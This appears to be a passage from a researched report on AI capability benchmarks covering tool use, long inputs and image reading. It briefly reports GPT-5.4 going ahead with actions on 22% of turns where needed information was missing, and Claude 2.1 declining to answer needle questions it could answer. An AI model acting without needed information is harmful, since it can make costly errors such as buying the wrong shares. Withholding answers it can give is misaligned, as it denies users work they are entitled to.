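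Later versions therefore added conversations with several turns, and some of the scores look very low. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on all 800 of these tasks. It scored 34.0%, below open models a fraction of the size of leading systems. They traced much of the low score to the grader. Half of the tasks leave out a necessary function or detail on one turn, where the model is supposed to ask for it. The grader skips that turn, so a model that guesses loses no points there. The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, so a model that stops to ask again on a later turn can fail the whole task.

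Liu and Han derived a better measure from the same test, where many of these tasks have a matching version with nothing missing. For 223 of these pairs, they counted how often each model tried to act when it had everything it needed and how often it held back when it didn't. A model that always acts or always asks averages 50% across the two rates. GPT-5.4 averaged 80.7%, the best of seven models, although it ranked sixth by official score on the same incomplete tasks. Adding one line that told it not to ask questions raised its official scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable change in the quality of its decisions.

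The 34% figure is therefore a poor measure of GPT-5.4's judgement, which was comparatively good but far from safe. The model went ahead with an action on 22% of the turns where information was missing. In a real brokerage account, that could mean buying the wrong shares.

### τ-bench and reliability

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested judgement in a more realistic setting. It came from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. A language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. The model under test has a policy document and functions for reading and changing the shop's database. At the end, the grader checks that the database matches the one correct outcome and that the customer received any information they needed. The benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline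 tasks.

GPT-4o scored highest in June 2024, with 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its retail failures and found mainly problems other than format. In 55% of them, it used a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong information, such as choosing the wrong lamp from a complicated inventory. In another 25%, it made the wrong decision under the shop's rules. For example, the policy allowed only one exchange per order, but GPT-4o exchanged one item before dealing with the second, which it then couldn't exchange. In the remaining 19%, it completed only part of a longer request.

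A shop also needs an agent that works every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the chance of success on each attempt is 90%, then pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The older measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and for the same model pass@8 would be almost 100%. To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, they calculate

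C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail, its chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. That is poor, but it would have been only 2% if the model had had the same 61% chance of success on every task. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks consistently and failed others consistently, which is easier to work around than random failure.

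*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a test of technical support for telecom customers, in which the customer also has functions to use and the agent must guide them. Scores dropped considerably when agents had to guide a user instead of doing everything themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists a telecom score of 99.3% for that model and at least 98.0% for the four others it includes, so the test was saturated within eight months of its release.

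Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% on the retail tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 61.2%, closing 79% of the gap to a perfect score in 20 months. The comparison is rough because Opus 4.6 took a revised version of the test. Anthropic left out the airline tasks because the test's maintainers had not yet fixed loopholes in the airline's policy.

In March 2026, Sierra made the tests harder with *τ³-Bench*, which adds tasks that require the agent to find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. Sierra reports that the best score on the banking version was about 63 points short of a perfect score, or near 37%.

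Sierra also gave the original kind of task to models that hold live spoken conversations. *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while the best text models scored about 85%. Voice models closed about two-thirds of their gap to text models in those eight months. Most of the rise, 29 points, came with the release of a single voice model from xAI.

### MCP-Atlas

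The functions in τ-bench are simulated and few. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that run on 36 real MCP servers, with the errors and usage limits of real services. Each task gives the model 6 to 37 tools, of which it needs only 2 to 8, and the request never names them. Almost every task combines tools from at least two servers. Bandi and colleagues grade only the final answer, which passes if it includes at least 75% of a list of expected facts, regardless of how the model reached it.

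The best of the 20 models tested, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks. Software diagnosed about 6,900 failures and classed 63.3% as problems of understanding and reasoning and 36.7% as problems with the tool calls themselves. The most common mistake was stopping too early, which accounted for 41.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 36.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's, but less than 4% of the failures of their successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. More of the successors' failures came from combining the retrieved facts incorrectly.

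The top score had risen again by July 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 85.8%, compared with 59.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Part of this 26-point difference comes from the test's setup, because Opus 4.6 scored at least 67.6% when Bandi and colleagues ran the test. The true gain over those five months is probably no more than 18 points.

Reliability seems to have improved too. On Toolathlon Verified, a test of 108 office and business tasks with more than 600 tools, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and completed 73.1% of tasks on all three attempts. Scores on harder work are still low. On AutomationBench, where an agent must navigate a simulated company's software and follow its policies, Opus 5 scored 26.0%, up from 17.0% for its predecessor.

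### Format, training or better reasoning

Constrained decoding, which forces a model's output to follow a required format, had a large effect on single calls. In one experiment reported by .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding software, it raised the score of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, from 58.73% to 84.25% on the Berkeley leaderboard. The model recovered over 60% of its lost points without any training. Constrained decoding would help much less on longer tasks. Malformed arguments caused only 6.9% of the diagnosed failures on MCP-Atlas, and it wouldn't prevent all of those.

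There is good evidence that dedicated training also helped. Yao and colleagues found that the best models consistently did better when they used the function calling their developers had trained them for than when they wrote commands as text. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026), a model trained on artificial conversations outscored DeepSeek and a leading Gemini model on the Berkeley leaderboard.

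The effects of such training can be narrow. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that the training raised a small Qwen model's score from 11.7% to 31.7% on Berkeley tasks with a missing function, while its score on tasks with long inputs fell from 28.3% to 21.1%. Each sample had only 60 tasks. The grader also skips the turn where the function is missing, so the model may have improved more at the rest of the task than at noticing that the function was missing.

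Gains in tool use that come from better reasoning are the hardest to measure. Sierra reports that the best reasoning models score 85% on its text tasks, compared with 54% for GPT-4.1, a strong model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The 31-point difference is best read as an upper limit on the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models are also newer and have presumably had more practice with tools.

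A model can reason well and still use tools poorly. OpenAI's o3 Pro was a leading model in mathematics and programming, yet it passed only 44.5% of MCP-Atlas tasks, and in 40.1% of its failures it never called a tool. That share fell to 22.9% for GPT-5.1, 8.8% for GPT-5.2 and 3.0% for GPT-5.4, then rose to 13.0% for GPT-5.5. Because it changes this much between releases, it seems to depend more on how OpenAI trained each model than on how well the model can reason.

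## Finding and using information in very long inputs

A model's input can become very long when it reads a novel or the code of a large program, or when it works as an agent for hours, because every tool call adds its result to the input. A model's context window is the most input it can accept at once, measured in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Its data start with 8,000 tokens for Google's PaLM 2 in May 2023 and reach 2 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro a year later.

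A model can accept a long text and still use it badly. Its effective context length is the input length up to which it performs above a stated standard. For years this was far shorter than the context window, the maximum length the model could accept.

### Why long inputs were hard

One obstacle was the computation and memory that long inputs required. Language models rely on attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. An input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so increasing the input 125-fold, from 8,000 tokens to 1 million, requires about 15,600 times as many comparisons. Early software also stored all the comparisons in one table. FlashAttention, published in 2022, works through the table in small blocks without storing all of it. The result and the number of comparisons stay the same, but the memory needed grows only in proportion to the input's length. Ring attention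 spreads one input over many processors, and sparse attention skips most of the comparisons. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists these methods among the advances that made long windows practical.

Models also had trouble with word order beyond the lengths they had trained on. Most models mark a token's position by rotating its numbers through angles that depend on how far along the text it is. A model that has only trained on texts of 4,096 tokens has never met the angles for later positions, and its output quickly turns to nonsense. Position interpolation, a method from 2023, squeezes the new positions into the familiar range:

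p′ = p × (L / L′)

where p is the token's real position, L the old maximum length and L′ the new one. To go from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, the software divides every position by eight, and the model then needs only a short period of further training. A refinement called YaRN squeezes some of the angles less than others, so that the model can still tell neighbouring words apart.

The remaining obstacle was a shortage of long documents, because most web pages are short. Developers collected books and whole code repositories, and left long texts until the end of pre-training because they take more compute to train on. Meta extended Llama 3.1's context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens of text, only about 5% of the total. In post-training, it found that artificial long examples worked best when they made up just 0.1% of the mix.

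### The needle test and what it missed

In November 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt published a test called "needle in a haystack". He hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among many essays on other subjects, then asked a language model what to do in San Francisco. He varied the length of the text and the sentence's position in it. GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted up to 128,000 tokens, began to miss the sentence when the text exceeded about 73,000 tokens, mostly when the sentence was in the first half.

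Claude 2.1 did much worse, but Anthropic raised its score from 27% to 98% without further training, by starting the model's answer with a few words about finding the most relevant sentence. The model had evidently been able to find the needle all along but often declined to answer because the sentence fitted so badly with the essays around it. By March 2024 both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus were finding over 99% of needles, so the test was saturated about four months after it appeared.

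The near-perfect scores were misleading because the test was easy. The needle stood out from its surroundings, shared words with the question and held the whole answer. Nvidia's RULER, published in April 2024, added tasks with several needles, chains of variables to follow and words to count. Its passing threshold was 85.6%, the score of a small Llama 2 model on inputs of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 stayed above that only up to 64,000 tokens, half its context window. Qin and colleagues note that most models stayed above it for no more than half of theirs.

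NoLiMa (2025), from researchers at Adobe and LMU Munich, removed the words shared by the question and the "needle", the sentence the model has to find. For example, the needle might be "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question "Who has been to Dresden?" The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because it can't match words. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

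Later in 2025 the company Chroma tested 18 models on tasks that it kept equally simple as the input grew, such as copying out a list of repeated words. The models still became less reliable on longer inputs, and they did worse when the input contained passages similar to the one they had to find. Chroma benefits from this result because it sells a database for picking out short relevant passages, but the result agrees with the academic tests.

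### How fast effective length grew

Results on these harder tests were weak, but progress was fast. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the input length at which models still reach 80% accuracy on two long-input tests. For the top models, this length rose more than 250-fold in nine months.

The record has clearly risen, but the size of the increase is uncertain. It was about 6,900 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 and about 877,000 for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. That 128-fold rise differs from the published figure, presumably because the published figure comes from a trend fitted to several models. The size of the increase also depends heavily on the last model. Three earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the previous three months, ranged from about 13,600 to 122,500 tokens. Without the June version, the record would have been about 142,000 tokens, a 21-fold rise,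 which is still very fast for nine months.

In the same data, the size of a model's context window is a poor guide to how much text it can use accurately. Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepts 10 million tokens, more than any other model in the list, but its accuracy fell below 80% after 464 tokens. Reasoning before answering made a large difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 80% at about 2,300 tokens in its ordinary mode and at about 11,200 in a second entry marked "8k", which probably refers to a budget of 8,000 tokens for reasoning.

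### The rise and fall of Claude's MRCR score

The most instructive case is a test called MRCR, for multi-round co-reference resolution. The model receives a long conversation in which a user asks for many pieces of writing and repeats some requests word for word, such as asking eight times for a poem about the same animal. It must then reproduce a specific one, such as the fourth poem, so it has to keep count as well as find the poems. The score is 2M/T, where M is the amount of text in the answer that matches the correct piece and T is the combined length of the two, so a perfect copy scores 1.

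The hardest version has eight identical requests, or "needles", and its longest inputs run to about a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 18.5% on these inputs. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which closed 73% of the gap between Sonnet's score and a perfect score in under five months. Anthropic also reported 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 32.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both Claude models had a 64,000-token reasoning budget, so a bigger budget can't explain the improvement. Better training probably does, though Opus is also the larger model and Anthropic has not published what it changed.

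In April 2026 the score at a million tokens fell to 32.2% with Claude Opus 4.7, according to the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. On inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, it fell from 91.9% to 59.2%. The drop erased about three-quarters of the earlier gain at a million tokens in roughly two months, although the model improved on most other tests. The table lists these scores alongside those for GraphWalks, the test that Anthropic now prefers.

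| Model | MRCR, 256,000 tokens | MRCR, 1 million tokens | GraphWalks search, both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 18.5% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not reported | not reported | 77.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not reported | not reported | 85.3% |

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, responded that the company had kept MRCR in its report for scientific honesty but was slowly phasing it out. He objected that the test piles up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs. He considered GraphWalks a better sign of applied reasoning and said Opus 4.7 did very well on long code in Anthropic's own use.

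The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz offered a different explanation in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026). As he understood it, Opus 4.6 got its score with a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. Users of the new model can't set a fixed budget and must use adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model sets the length of its own reasoning.

Adaptive thinking can't be the whole cause, because Opus 4.6 also had that mode. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% at a million tokens with adaptive thinking at maximum effort, only slightly below its score with a fixed budget. If reasoning explains the fall, Opus 4.7 must reason for less time in the same mode or benefit less from its reasoning. This is plausible, and Mowshowitz links several of the model's other weak results to the same cause. He suspects that Anthropic was trying to save computing power.

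Cherny described which test Anthropic reports and relies on, but he didn't say that the company had stopped training for the skill. The episode therefore doesn't show that the skill faded because Anthropic withdrew its effort. Opus 4.7's training data also run to January 2026, compared with May 2025 for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic did a good deal of new training. If Opus 4.6's score depended on particular exercises that Anthropic didn't repeat, Opus 4.7 may never have learned the skill. Running both models with the same number of reasoning tokens would help to separate these explanations, but neither Anthropic nor Mowshowitz reports such a test.

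The episode shows that a rapid gain can be narrow and temporary. A business that relied on Opus 4.6 to tell similar records apart in a long file could have got worse results by upgrading to Opus 4.7. The skill was still achievable, since CodingFleet's *Context Window Lie* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% at a million tokens. Opus 4.7 did not get worse at everything involving long texts, though. One user quoted by Mowshowitz gives each new model the same long, unpublished story full of characters who lie to one another, and found that Opus 4.7 was the first to understand it consistently.

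### GraphWalks

GraphWalks fills the input with a list of one-way links between points, where each point is named by a string of random-looking characters. In the easier task, the model lists every point that links directly to a given one, which mostly means searching the list. In the harder task, breadth-first search, it lists every point exactly a certain number of steps away from a given point, so it has to find the first set of links before it knows where to look for the next.

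The grader combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are four correct points and the model lists five points, three of them correct, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 67%.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.96% on the easier task at 256,000 tokens and 97.5% at a million. On the harder task, it scored 91.1% and 79.4% at those lengths, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9% and 68.1%. For these two models, the table averages the scores at the two lengths, which have 100 problems each, to match the combined scores Anthropic published for its earlier models. On that basis, Claude models closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on the harder task in about nine months. General progress must account for some of this,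 because Mythos 5 is in a more powerful class of model than Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-5.5 scored 73.7% and 45.4% on the harder task, but the comparison may understate its performance. In many problems the correct answer is that no points qualify, and the original grader gives that answer zero. Anthropic corrected the grader and clarified the question when testing its own models. The GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI may not have made the same changes.

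### Skills that still weaken with length

Tests from 2026 that cover more kinds of work find that long inputs are still a problem. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on eight abilities, seven of them at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. To summarise performance over the whole range, they calculate the area under the curve of score against length:

AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2, divided by (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

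where sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ. Each length is double the one before, so the last step, from about 500,000 tokens to 1 million, makes up half of the result. A model that scores 90 at every length up to 500,000 and 30 at a million gets about 75.

Extending the range of input lengths from 128,000 tokens to 1 million lowered the models' overall scores by 24.3% on average. The drop was only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest over the full range, but 60.5% for one version of GLM-4.7. The drop also varied by ability. GPT-5.2 still scored 98% at learning to classify from examples in the input, but its retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 and its question-answering score from 75 to 31. Some of that decline occurred because GPT-5.2 accepts only 400,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model.

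Qin and colleagues used 6,550 questions about real documents to study why some long inputs are harder than others of the same length. One measure, dispersion, is the share of irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. For example, if the evidence in a 100,000-token document is two 500-token passages with 49,000 irrelevant tokens between them, dispersion is 49,000 out of 99,000, or 0.49. As documents got longer, scores dropped sharply when the evidence was scattered but stayed fairly stable when it was in one place. This helps explain why results on needle tests looked so good, since a single needle has a dispersion of zero.

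Models can also fail when a question requires more checking, even if the text is the same length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tests models on searching a list of about 128,000 tokens for a run of words that meets a simple rule. Most did much worse when told to find every such run than when told to find any one, although the list contained only one, so the correct answer was the same. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and did better.

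The largest remaining weakness may be keeping track of changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) separates three skills. Recall means finding a fact in the input. State tracking means working out how things stand after a series of changes, such as which cup holds a ball after many swaps, or what a file contains after many edits. Pattern learning means predicting something new from many past cases, such as a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. An agent that loses track of its own steps in a long computer task is failing at state tracking.

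At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models had nearly perfect recall, but they often did no better than a naive guess on the tasks involving cups, piles of coins and a simulated list of stock market orders. Among the models that Yen and colleagues tested at different lengths, scores on some of the new tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Pattern-learning scores also fell, after some early gains, even though longer inputs contain more examples to learn from.

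Post-training made some of these skills worse. Yen and colleagues compared several open models with their base versions, which had not been post-trained, and the base versions generally did as well or better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B were worse by up to one standard deviation. Many reasoning models wrote out every step and ran out of space before giving an answer, one of them at the 817th step of a cups problem. Others inferred a false pattern from two examples. The laboratories had trained these models mainly to reason, and methods that help with a mathematics problem can work poorly on a long log of small changes.

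That finding is limited to open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base versions. The reasoning models had 16,000 extra tokens. Raising this to 32,000 helped little, but even 32,000 is far too few to copy out a log of 128,000. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to rely on code, although an agent could solve the cups problem with a few lines of it. Huang and colleagues, who used each developer's recommended settings, found that longer inputs generally hurt the performance of reasoning models less than that of others. The two results are compatible, because reasoning can help with most long inputs and still fail on those that need thousands of small updates.

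Developers are also working on ways to avoid keeping everything in the input. Agents have usually relied on compaction, in which the model replaces its earlier work with a summary when the window fills up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces a new way for the company's programming agent to preserve and retrieve earlier work. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the model, whose MRCR score had fallen sharply, is better at keeping notes in files, so new tasks need less text at the start. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that access to such notes improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

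## Reading documents, charts and screenshots

Many documents reach a model as images, such as scanned contracts, charts in a report or screenshots of a program. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, and it has to turn each image into tokens, the units it uses for text. Software first cuts the image into small squares, often 14 pixels on a side. A neural network called a vision encoder converts each square into a list of numbers that also reflects the squares around it. Many models then merge neighbouring squares, and another small network translates the result into the form the language model uses for words. Anthropic's limits for recent Claude models are consistent with one token for every 28 by 28 pixels, a rate at which 4,784 tokens cover about 3.75 million pixels.

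Early vision-language models accepted only small images, so software shrank anything larger. Qwen-VL, a 2023 model from Alibaba, worked at 448 by 448 pixels (Li, Meng and colleagues, *ScreenSpot-Pro*, 2025). An A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch is about 2,340 pixels tall, and a lower-case letter in 10-point type is about 14 pixels tall. Shrinking the page to 448 pixels leaves the letter under 3 pixels tall, too few to tell an "e" from a "c". A line one pixel wide nearly disappears because the software averages it with the white around it, and the model can only guess at the detail that was lost.

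### Ways to recover the detail

An early fix was to cut a large image into tiles of the size the encoder accepts, encode each one separately, and add a shrunken copy of the whole image as an overview. InternVL 1.5, an open model from 2024, could use up to 40 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. Tiling keeps small text legible, but a cut can run through a word or a line on a chart.

Developers also trained encoders to accept larger images directly. UGround, a model that locates buttons on screens, takes images of up to 1344 by 1344 pixels. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens, so larger images make requests slower and more expensive.

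Models also needed training examples to learn to read what they could now see, and labelling charts by hand is slow. A program can generate a table of numbers, draw it as a chart and write questions that the table answers. Pages rendered from text work the same way, because the source text is the correct transcript. Such examples are easy to produce, but they tend to look alike. In *CharXiv*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions about charts from three older tests, and the accuracy of an open model called SPHINX V2 fell from 63.2% to 28.7%. The model's training data included material from some of those tests.

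To train models to read screens, developers use screenshots paired with the name and coordinates of each button or menu. They can collect these pairs in bulk from web pages because a browser records where it draws everything. UGround, a model for locating buttons, was trained on about 10 million examples, according to *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), which describes another such model.

The most recent fix is a tool for cropping and zooming. The model views the whole image, selects a part for the harness to enlarge, and answers from the enlarged view. This needs no new encoder, but the model has to select the right part.

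### DocVQA and ChartQA

DocVQA is a set of questions about scanned business documents, such as the date on a letter, and ChartQA is a set of questions about charts. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 88.4% on DocVQA and 78.5% on ChartQA. By June 2024 Anthropic reported 95.2% and 90.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People score about 98% on DocVQA, so the two tests were close to saturation after 15 months.

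ChartQA was easier than it looked. Wang and colleagues point out that its charts came from only four websites, each with a uniform style. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on ChartQA but only 47.1% on the harder questions in their test, CharXiv.

### CharXiv

CharXiv consists of 2,323 charts from scientific papers in eight subjects. Software picked out figures that resembled charts, and graduate students viewed them ten at a time, each time choosing one that differed from those they already had. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and blurry images. Many of the remaining charts combine several plots, or mix lines and bars in a single plot.

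Each chart has four descriptive questions, drawn from 19 templates, about things like axis labels and the number of marked values. One of the four is deliberately unanswerable, such as a question about the title of an untitled chart. Each chart also has one reasoning question, which might require comparing two curves or estimating a value. GPT-4V generated ten candidates for this question, and a student picked one, changed one or wrote a new one. Answering requires no expert knowledge or access to the paper's text.

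People scored 80.5% on the reasoning questions. The researchers recruited these participants themselves and gave them the same instructions as the models. GPT-4o had the best score of 24 models in June 2024, with 47.1%, and scored 10.8% when it had to guess without seeing the charts. It came much closer to people on descriptive questions, with 84.5% against 92.1%, except when counting the labelled marks on a chart's axes. People did this correctly 93% of the time and GPT-4o 60% of the time, while 20 of the 24 models scored below 10%.

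In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.5% on the reasoning questions, so 64% of the gap between GPT-4o and people had closed in 20 months. In June, Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Claude Fable 5, scored 88.9% without tools. That is above the human baseline, though Wang and colleagues suspect that careless participants and grading errors made the baseline too low. Anthropic graded Mythos 5 with a Claude model, whereas the original test used GPT-4o, so small differences from the 2024 scores mean little.

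A higher limit on image size can't explain this rise, because no chart in CharXiv is more than 1,024 pixels on a side, which was already within the limits of earlier Claude models. Anthropic has not published what it changed in training, and some of the gain must come from Mythos 5's better general reasoning.

### ScreenSpot-Pro

A model that operates a computer by clicking has to know exactly where to click. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) describes ScreenSpot, a 2024 test of this ability with 1,272 instructions for phones, websites and desktop programs. For each instruction, the model sees a screenshot and must give the position of the right button or menu. Many of the screenshots were cropped from a larger screen, which made the targets unrealistically big.

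Li and colleagues published ScreenSpot-Pro in January 2025 to test the same skill on full screens of professional software. People with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD captured screenshots during their ordinary work and drew a box around each target. An answer is correct if the chosen point falls inside the box. The test has 1,581 instructions for 23 programs and three operating systems. The average target covers 0.07% of the screen, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. ScreenSpot-Pro requires no planning, unlike OSWorld, which tests whole computer tasks.

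The best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%, and GPT-4o scored 0.8%. OS-Atlas is much smaller, but its developers had trained it specifically to find things on screens.

Li and colleagues then more than doubled OS-Atlas's score without training it further. In their simplest method, the model guesses a point, software cuts out a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel square around it, and the model guesses again from the crop. This raised the score to 40.2%. Smaller crops worked less well, probably because they removed useful surroundings.

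A more elaborate method, ScreenSeekeR, reached 48.1% by using GPT-4o to guide the search. GPT-4o suggested which parts of the screen to search and what might be near the target, since a "new" button is often near a "delete" button. OS-Atlas located those areas, and the search continued within the most promising ones. GPT-4o could evidently predict how programs arrange their buttons, although it could hardly ever give a button's exact position.

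Cropping with ScreenSeekeR raised OS-Atlas's score from 28.1% to 64.1% on targets with text labels, but only from 4.0% to 22.4% on icons without labels. Li and colleagues note that professional icons have specialised meanings that rarely appear in web data. Seeing an unfamiliar icon more clearly doesn't reveal what it does, so for these targets the models probably lacked knowledge as well as resolution.

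By October 2025 *GUI-Spotlight* reported 52.8% for a small model that learned to narrow its search step by step. It used only 18,500 training examples, but that understates the training the skill required, because the model was built on one that already specialised in screens. When the researchers started from a general model instead, the score rose from 26.8% to 38.7%.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 87.3% without tools. In 17 months, this closed 84% of the gap between the best result of January 2025 and a perfect score.

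The scores in between are less certain. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report, lists 69.0% for Opus 4.6 and 79.5% for Opus 4.7. But BestHub's *Claude Opus 4.7’s Visual and Long‑Context Leap* describes a rise from 57.7% to 69.0% at low resolution, and gives 79.5% as a high-resolution score. That would make both 69.0% and 79.5% Opus 4.7 scores.

BestHub's version seems more likely. All Things How also lists 74.0% for Opus 4.6 on FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, but Anthropic had published 58.0% without tools and 78.3% with a cropping tool. The summary's Opus 4.6 column may contain low-resolution results for Opus 4.7.

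### How much was only a limit on input

Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, or about 3.75 million pixels. Anthropic says this is more than three times as many as earlier Claude models could take. The higher limit applies automatically, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* notes that the larger images use more tokens. On a very large screen, the average ScreenSpot-Pro target would have filled about one token under the old limit and more than three under the new one.

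BestHub reports that Opus 4.7 gained 11.3 points over Opus 4.6 with small images and another 10.5 when it could see larger ones. If those figures are right, nearly half of the improvement came from the higher limit on image size and the rest from other changes.

The security company XBOW saw a bigger jump. Its software has to log in to websites, so the company tests models on 200 cases from real login pages in which the model must click one of several small buttons. The right button should be obvious, but the model has to give precise coordinates. In *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026), the company reports that accuracy rose from 54.5% with Opus 4.6 to 98.5% with Opus 4.7.

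The larger images don't seem to explain all of this, because Ziegler also writes that recent Opus models had been getting worse on the test. Nothing suggests that their image limit had shrunk, so something else must have changed. One possibility is a mix-up over coordinates. If software shrinks a screenshot from 1,920 to 1,568 pixels across, a button 1,500 pixels from the left edge moves to 1,225. A model that answers "1,225" has located the button correctly in the smaller image but misses it by 275 pixels on the real screen. A higher limit would prevent this error because the screenshot would no longer need shrinking. This is only a guess, since Ziegler doesn't give the size of the screenshots, but Anthropic did find that Mythos 5 was occasionally confused by two copies of an image at different sizes.

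Another way to check is to give a model a cropping tool, which lets it see more detail without changing its image limit. The table compares Mythos 5 with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with the old limit. The tools were a cropping tool and Python.

| Test | Mythos Preview, no tools | Mythos Preview, tools | Mythos 5, no tools | Mythos 5, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 79.3% | 93.0% | 87.3% | 90.7% |
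| FigQA | 82.4% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| CharXiv reasoning | 86.2% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| ChartQAPro | 71.2% | 73.6% | 71.6% | 72.9% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, Mythos 5 scored 8 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools and slightly lower with them. Mythos Preview could already find most of the targets when it could zoom in, so its lower score without tools was mostly due to not seeing enough detail. On CharXiv, where the charts fit within the old image size limit, the difference without tools was only 2.7 points.

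The models also had to learn to use the cropping tool well. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on CharXiv by only 2.8 points without tools, but by 8.7 points with a cropping tool. Much of the weakness on small buttons and dense figures therefore came from a limit on input, so cropping the image is a useful check before concluding from a low score that a model lacks the skill. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, however, most of the progress since 2024 came from the models themselves.

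### Visual skills that stayed weak

Scores on ChartQAPro, the last test in the table, hardly changed with either a newer model or better tools. Its 1,341 charts come from 157 sources and include infographics and dashboards, and some of its questions have no answer. The models may still lack a skill the test requires, but its fixed grading rules may also reject some correct answers.

Spatial reasoning is further behind. In Blueprint-Bench 2, a model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws a floor plan. Random guessing scores 0% and a perfect plan scores 100%. Anthropic reports scores of 38.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 36.2% for GPT-5.5, compared with 58.6% for people. Even if each photograph is clear, the model has to work out how rooms connect when no single picture shows them together.

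Models also have trouble reproducing exact shapes. In BenchCAD, a model sees several views of a machine part and writes code to build it. The score is the volume shared by the model's part and the real one, divided by the volume they cover together. On a sample of 1,000 parts, Mythos 5 scored 0.38 out of 1 without tools and 0.65 with tools that let it draw its attempt and compare it with the original. It could evidently notice and fix many of its mistakes, but was poor at getting the shape right the first time.

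Counting may be another weakness. Roboflow, a computer vision company, found that Opus 4.7 passed 26 of 30 text recognition tasks but only 2 of 10 object counting tasks. Ten tasks in a single run are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is less surprising given that GPT-4o had trouble counting marks on axes in 2024.

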